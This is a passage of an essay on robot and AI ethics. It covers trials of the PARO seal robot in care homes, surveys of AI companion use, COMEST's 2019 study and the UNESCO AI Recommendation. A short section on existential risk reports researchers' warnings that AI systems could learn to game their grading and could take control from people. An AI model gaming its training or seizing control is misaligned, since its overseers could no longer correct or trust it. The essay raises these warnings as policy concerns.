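Consent is difficult because many people with dementia cannot give it. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) describe a workable procedure in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*. Relatives or guardians signed the forms, the researchers asked residents for verbal agreement where possible, and on the day staff checked that each resident was willing. The researchers also excluded anyone who showed an aversion to the seal. These residents got much more protection than the travellers in Montréal did. The trial would probably not be independent enough for Parizeau, because PARO's developer is a co-author,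 though he took no part in choosing sites or in collecting or analysing data.

The trial took place in six Japanese group homes. For a month, staff put PARO on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, and otherwise did not get involved. The analysis covered 85 residents, 53 in the once-weekly group and 32 in the three-times-weekly group. The burden that residents' symptoms placed on carers fell by 3.29 points more with three sessions a week than with one (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26, on a scale of 0 to 60). The symptoms themselves did not differ significantly between the groups.

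There is reason to be cautious about this result. The study had no group without a robot, the pandemic stopped recruitment well short of the planned 147 people, and the two groups differed at the start. The care workers who filled in the questionnaires also knew how often the seal came.

Kim and Jeon reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots, with 2,476 participants ranging from old people with dementia to autistic children, and could pool results from 20 of them. Of seven kinds of outcome, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad category that includes delusions, anxiety and apathy, improved significantly. Agitation, which they also analysed separately, did not. The effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84), and it was no longer significant in five of six checks that each left out one study. In a new setting, the effect could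 plausibly range from some harm to a large benefit. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use, and that robots should add to human care rather than replace it.

Care homes were already using companion robots when Parizeau wrote, so she was right that their use had begun before there was proof of their effects. These trials largely do not test her fear for relationships, because none of the seven outcomes measures the time that staff or family spend with a patient.

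### Is selling a product an experiment?

Releasing social robots is not an experiment in the ordinary sense. An experimenter sets out to learn something and arranges to measure it, whereas the airport restaurant wanted customers. If every launch with uncertain social effects were an experiment on human subjects, televisions and telephones would have needed everyone's consent too, and no airport could collect that. One could even say the trouble with releasing social robots is that people bear the risk of an experiment but nobody learns much from it.

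Parizeau's comparison works better for people who cannot avoid the robot than for an adult who buys a robot dog. A care home resident or a pupil depends on an institution that has chosen the robot, much as a patient depends on a hospital. Her remedy also resembles the licensing of medicines more than the rule of consent, because it would stop a sale even to a willing buyer. Some review of this kind already exists. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has certified PARO as a biofeedback device.

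Requiring proof that a companion robot is useful may be too strict for some homes. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) describes five women aged 85 to 90 who had cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis and lived with a small talking robot. Their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve, but they enjoyed the conversations, and four wanted to keep using the robot. Five cases are weak evidence about its effects. Still, an old woman can have a cat or a radio without anyone showing that it is therapeutic, and it is not obvious why a robot she likes should face a stricter test unless it does harm.

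The more serious objection is that withholding robots can also cause harm where there are no carers. A precautionary rule that covers only the risks of acting leaves out this harm. Inoue and colleagues report that 29.1 per cent of Japan's population is 65 or older and that the country expects a continuing shortage of care workers. Kim and Jeon cite a projected worldwide shortfall of 12.9 million health professionals by 2035. Parizeau would reply that shortages come partly from the low value societies put on care. She is probably right, but higher wages will take years to fill the posts, and residents need help in the meantime.

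The harm done by delay depends on the robot. Companion robots have so little proven benefit that waiting for better trials does little harm. Delaying a machine that lifts patients does more, because it can spare a nurse's back and leave the nurse's relationship with the patient intact. In his chapter in the same book, Félix-Antoine Pageau accepts robots as tools that lighten the work of health professionals but rejects them as carers. Parizeau's demand would be easier to defend if she made the same distinction.

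### AI companions

Parizeau wanted similar rules for AI and digital technology more broadly, and companions no longer need a body. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than the others. The researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so the survey does not suggest that young people have replaced friends with AI.

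The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a representative American survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The figures measure use, not harm, but they bear on Parizeau's question about protection because an age limit protects few children when so many get past it.

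Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on cause in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness (an estimated effect of −0.10, p = 0.03), and participants met more people in person and spent more time socialising. These results may not apply to AI companions or to teenagers, because 84.4 per cent of participants used AI mostly for productivity.

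Participants said that during the break they asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to AI, which may be the most interesting detail for Parizeau's argument. If so, even a plain tool can take away occasions for contact, and Pageau's distinction between tools and carers is less firm than it looks. It also suggests that Parizeau was right to distrust the idea that one can remove the tasks from a relationship without changing the rest.

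Parizeau's more recent public work has turned to cities. *Penser l'artifice* (2025), the programme of a philosophy week at Cégep Garneau, lists her opening lecture on 27 October 2025 about "smart" cities, which use digital technology throughout. Residents cannot avoid this technology by walking past it, as travellers did with the robot. According to the abstract, Parizeau planned to discuss the economic, social and environmental consequences of smart cities, and how they change the way people find housing, work, travel and spend their free time together.

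## The 2019 study on AI and the UNESCO Recommendation that followed

In August 2018, when Parizeau chaired COMEST, UNESCO asked it for a preliminary study on the ethics of AI. An enlarged working group completed the study on 26 February 2019. The 2017 report had already discussed AI in robots that learn, but the new study is mostly about software outside robots, such as programs that select news or advise judges. It was also meant to help UNESCO decide whether to produce an international text on AI, and what kind.

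Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology on the commission, presented the study in Geneva that April. In the transcript of the session, WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls AI "a technology of the mind". He compares it to writing, which changed how people use their memory, and to the printing press, without which he thinks the scientific revolution could not have happened. The comparison suits UNESCO, whose fields are education, science, culture and communication, and the study covers each in turn. The comparison also helps COMEST notice slow changes that nobody intends, but it focuses on what AI does to people's thinking rather than on what AI systems might do by themselves.

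### Prediction without explanation

COMEST's best argument is that scientists usually want to know why something happens as well as what will happen next, but a machine-learning system can predict very well from patterns in data without producing an explanation that anyone can follow.

Suppose a system predicts from chest scans which patients will become seriously ill. It may have found an early sign of disease, or it may have learned to recognise the scanner at the hospital that treats the sickest patients, in which case its predictions will fail when the hospital buys a new one. With an explanation, doctors would know where they can rely on the prediction.

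COMEST connects this to public trust. Most people cannot check a scientific result, so they rely on scientists to give reasons and on other scientists to challenge those reasons. If nobody can give the reasons, people have less basis for that kind of trust. One could reply that doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and that good trials can justify trust without an explanation. This is fair, but only if researchers test a system in the conditions where people will use it, and keep testing when those conditions change.

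### Is a human in the loop enough?

COMEST doubts that it is enough to have a person make the final decision, which is the usual safeguard against an unexplained recommendation. A judge who cannot see why a program rates a defendant as dangerous has little basis for overruling it, and will have to justify herself if she does so and turns out to be wrong. Following the program is safer for her, so over time her decisions may become a formality.

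COMEST's main example is a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool uses public records to score the risk, and staff decide whether to investigate. The county hoped that data would make these decisions more objective. Drawing on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, COMEST objects that the tool's data over-represents poor families, because families leave records when they use public services but mostly not when they pay for private help. The tool can therefore rate a family as higher risk because it is poor. Staff will not discover this by examining one family's score, because the missing records belong to other families.

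Later research on the same tool is more encouraging about the staff. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about each case and used it. So a person in the loop can catch some individual errors, at least when she has her own evidence, but a bias that runs through the whole system is much harder for her to catch.

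This is hard to reconcile with one of the twelve principles at the end of the study, under which AI should respect human autonomy by "requiring human control at all times". If control means that a person approves each decision, COMEST has already explained why that approval may be a mere formality. The two passages are consistent only if control means more broadly that people decide whether to use a system, limit what it may do, hear complaints, and can change it or switch it off. In Allegheny County, this would mean that officials and residents could challenge the choice of data as well as individual scores. Even then, "at all times" is too strong, because nobody supervises each decision of a spam filter or needs to.

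### General-purpose systems and existential risk

COMEST wrote in 2019 that AI systems were good at particular tasks and that general-purpose systems did not exist. This is out of date, since a single model can now write software, translate, tutor a pupil and discuss a medical scan. Models can also do longer tasks than before. The evaluator METR rates tasks, most of them in software, by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the best models at the time completed about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, and later models have managed much longer ones.

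COMEST went through education, science and culture one at a time. That method is weaker now that the same model is used in classrooms, laboratories and newsrooms, because a mistake in its training can appear in all three at once.

COMEST mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, once in the study, where it reports a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking without analysing it. Prominent AI researchers have given similar warnings. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that AI systems could take control from people. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they can learn to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said publicly since 2023 that AI more intelligent than people may arrive sooner than he once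 expected, and that we do not know how to control it.

These forecasts may be wrong. COMEST could also have argued in 2019 that discrimination by software was already happening and deserved attention first. But its own precautionary principle covers harm that is plausible but uncertain, so uncertainty alone was a poor reason to say so little. An analysis would also have tested the principle of human control. COMEST treats control as something governments should require, but Hinton warns that nobody may know how to provide it.

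### Why COMEST wanted a Recommendation

COMEST preferred a Recommendation over a Declaration because states could then agree on specific measures as well as principles. Companies, universities and professional bodies had already published many lists of principles for AI, and another would have added little. A Declaration would have been shorter and easier to agree on, and its principles might have aged better than detailed policy advice.

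UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document for the drafters, said that states would generally report on their measures every four years, the same interval as for the 1974 Recommendation on scientific researchers. UNESCO expected these reports to reveal gaps and new risks. A treaty would have created legal duties, but only for the states that ratified it.

A four-year reporting cycle is slow for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year after UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation, and a government could then have waited another three years to report. COMEST was still probably right to propose a Recommendation rather than a Declaration, which would have been no more binding and would have contained less for governments to report on.

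### From the study to the vote

UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019) records that the Executive Board welcomed the study. In November 2019, the General Conference told the Director-General to prepare a Recommendation within two years. The Director-General appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020. They met online because of the pandemic and produced a first version in six weeks of work.

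UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes the revisions and negotiations that followed. The experts revised their text after a worldwide consultation between June and August 2020. The text then went to governments, and 48 member states sent comments. Negotiators met online in April 2021 but got through only a very small part of the text in five days. They spent more than 40 hours in informal talks on over 300 amendments and finished at a second session in June.

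Some of the disputes changed the text. Negotiators stopped describing access to information, and being told about algorithmic processing, as rights. Russia got the words "on a voluntary basis" added, although several states thought this was already obvious. But Russia and Iran failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights, and negotiators kept the protection of whistle-blowers despite the two countries' concerns. The majority repeatedly argued that there was no need to weaken a non-binding text.

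UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) on 23 November 2021. The figure in the headline of UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) is the size of UNESCO's membership at the time. Fewer countries worked on the details, with 102 member states taking part in the formal negotiations and 70 countries in the informal talks.

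### What became of the twelve principles

The Recommendation cites COMEST's study near the start and adopts most of its principles. It rearranges them into four values and ten principles, followed by eleven areas of policy. In the table, the first four of COMEST's principles concern what AI is for, the next three concern whether people can understand it, and the last five concern who controls it and who is accountable for it.

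| COMEST's principle (2019) | What COMEST asks for | What the states adopted (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI that meets international human rights standards | The first of the four values, together with dignity |
| Inclusiveness | No bias and no new digital divide | A value of diversity and inclusiveness, and a principle of fairness |
| Flourishing | AI that improves the quality of life | A passage on quality of life, and a separate value on the flourishing of ecosystems |
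| Sustainability | Weighing AI's benefits against the environmental cost of the whole production cycle | A broader principle that includes social and economic goals |
| Explainability | Insight into how a system works | A joint principle with transparency |
| Transparency | Openness about training data | A joint principle with explainability |
| Awareness and literacy | A public that understands the basics of AI | A principle with the same name |
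| Autonomy | Human control at all times | Human oversight and determination |
| Responsibility | Developers and companies that consider ethics | A joint principle with accountability |
| Accountability | A way to establish who answers for AI's decisions | A joint principle with responsibility |
| Democracy | AI in line with democratic principles | No separate principle |
| Good governance | Regular government reports on AI in policing, intelligence and security | A general principle of governance that involves many groups |

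The Recommendation's most important omission concerns good governance. COMEST had asked governments for regular reports, which a journalist could check, on some of their most secretive uses of AI. The nearest provision in the Recommendation has oversight bodies monitor the AI that states acquire for sensitive uses such as law enforcement, but it does not name intelligence services.

The states also added principles on safety and security, on privacy, and on proportionality and doing no harm. It is odd that the twelve included neither privacy nor doing no harm, since both had been among COMEST's values for robots in 2017. Proportionality requires anyone using an AI method to show that it suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights, fits the context and has a rigorous scientific basis. Allegheny County would have to justify using its screening tool on these grounds before anyone discussed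 who checks the scores. The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single aim, so governments would have to apply it to each important use.

Under the same principle, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". UN News reported this as an explicit ban. The wording is clear, but the Recommendation is voluntary, so a state breaks no law by ignoring it.

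The states improved on COMEST's treatment of human control. They accept that people may hand over control in limited contexts for efficiency, as long as people make that choice and remain responsible for the results. They also extend oversight beyond individuals to the public, which is close to the broader meaning of control that COMEST needed.

The Recommendation is stricter about life-and-death decisions. It says "final human determination should apply" to them and to decisions that are hard to reverse. It also says people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI "as a rule", which allows exceptions. Some exceptions are hard to avoid, since a driverless car may have to brake before anyone could approve it. The Recommendation assigns responsibility to people and organisations according to their role in the system's life. Governments could therefore hold the company that runs a driverless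 taxi responsible rather than the passenger. COMEST's 2017 advice on cars did not provide for this.

The states also decided against recognising electronic persons, an idea COMEST had neither endorsed nor rejected by name. Under the Recommendation, AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves", and responsibility must always lie with a human being or an existing legal entity. UNESCO's rapporteur reported a strong consensus for this. Japan commented that states should keep the discussion open, because there was no international agreement and the question might matter later.

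### Robots, care and companions

The Recommendation's passages on robots closely match Parizeau's concerns, but they are not evidence of her influence, because her term as chair ended before the experts began drafting. The Recommendation calls for guidelines on how robots affect relationships between people, with particular attention to old people, children, toy robots, chatbots and companion robots. It also calls for research on the long-term effects on children, and says users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine, refuse it and ask for a person.

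The Recommendation keeps her demand for proof before sale mainly in health care. The states want regulation to ensure that AI for health is safe, effective and "scientifically and medically proven", with review by a research ethics committee before clinical use where necessary. They also want developers to consider patients' relationships with their families and with staff.

Outside health care, the Recommendation is weaker than Parizeau would want. Under it, developers and others involved with a system should test it before release if somebody has identified it as a potential risk to human rights, and they may test it in real-world conditions if needed. Parizeau wanted independent researchers to do the testing, and she objected to companies trying out robots on the public. A toy robot that slowly made a child less interested in other children might never count as a risk to human rights.

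### How states have used it

Most of the practical work so far has consisted of assessments. UNESCO launched two tools in Prague on 13 December 2022. One helps assess the ethical impact of an AI system. The other, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, helps a government find out whether its laws, institutions and technical skills are adequate. According to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, the methodology also covers the abilities of public servants, and UNESCO planned to support more than fifty countries.

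Governments have continued to take part. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) refers to the Recommendation as a global framework. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) describes a report on India that the country's technology ministry and UNESCO released at a summit in New Delhi. These reports show that the Recommendation is in use, but neither the reports nor a count of assessments can show that anyone is safer or better treated because of it.

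UNESCO worked with the government's own AI agency to assess El Salvador. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports praise for the country's strong legal structures, including laws on data protection and cybersecurity. El Salvador also suspended several constitutional rights under a state of emergency in March 2022. Good data laws are worth having, but they are weak evidence of how a government will treat people once it has their data.

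The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the Recommendation was negotiated, and attended as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. Since many of the leading AI companies are American, its departure removes one of the governments whose reports would matter most.

### Criticisms

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the main objection to texts of this kind in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), two years before the Recommendation. He argues that medicine can work with broad principles because doctors share the aim of helping patients, have long professional traditions, know how to turn principles into practice, and face legal and professional penalties. AI developers mostly lack these supports, and a voluntary Recommendation does not supply the penalties.

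Defenders of the Recommendation can argue that its content is so strong partly because it is not binding. The negotiators kept several demanding passages for that reason, and a treaty would probably have said less or attracted fewer states. Governments can also write the provisions into national law. This is a reasonable defence of having a Recommendation, but it depends on governments passing those laws.

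A second objection is that the Recommendation is too broad. Its 141 paragraphs range from brain-computer interfaces to job retraining. It does not rank its values, and calls for conflicts between them to be assessed in context. UNESCO can fairly answer that AI affects all these areas and that no single ranking would suit every case. Still, a government can carry out the easy parts, such as courses in digital skills, and report progress without addressing police surveillance.

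Critics can also ask why the world needed another set of guidelines. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) had already found 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, many of which shared a few themes, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. UNESCO answers that its text is the one that nearly all governments could negotiate, including those of poorer countries that had little say in earlier guidelines. The content offers some evidence for this. When the United Kingdom asked where a paragraph on human interconnectedness came from, it was told that it came from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

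The overlap has since spread to assessment tools. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs its own national AI assessments, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of them, completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. Different assessments can be useful if they cover different questions, but a small ministry has to find the staff to complete both.
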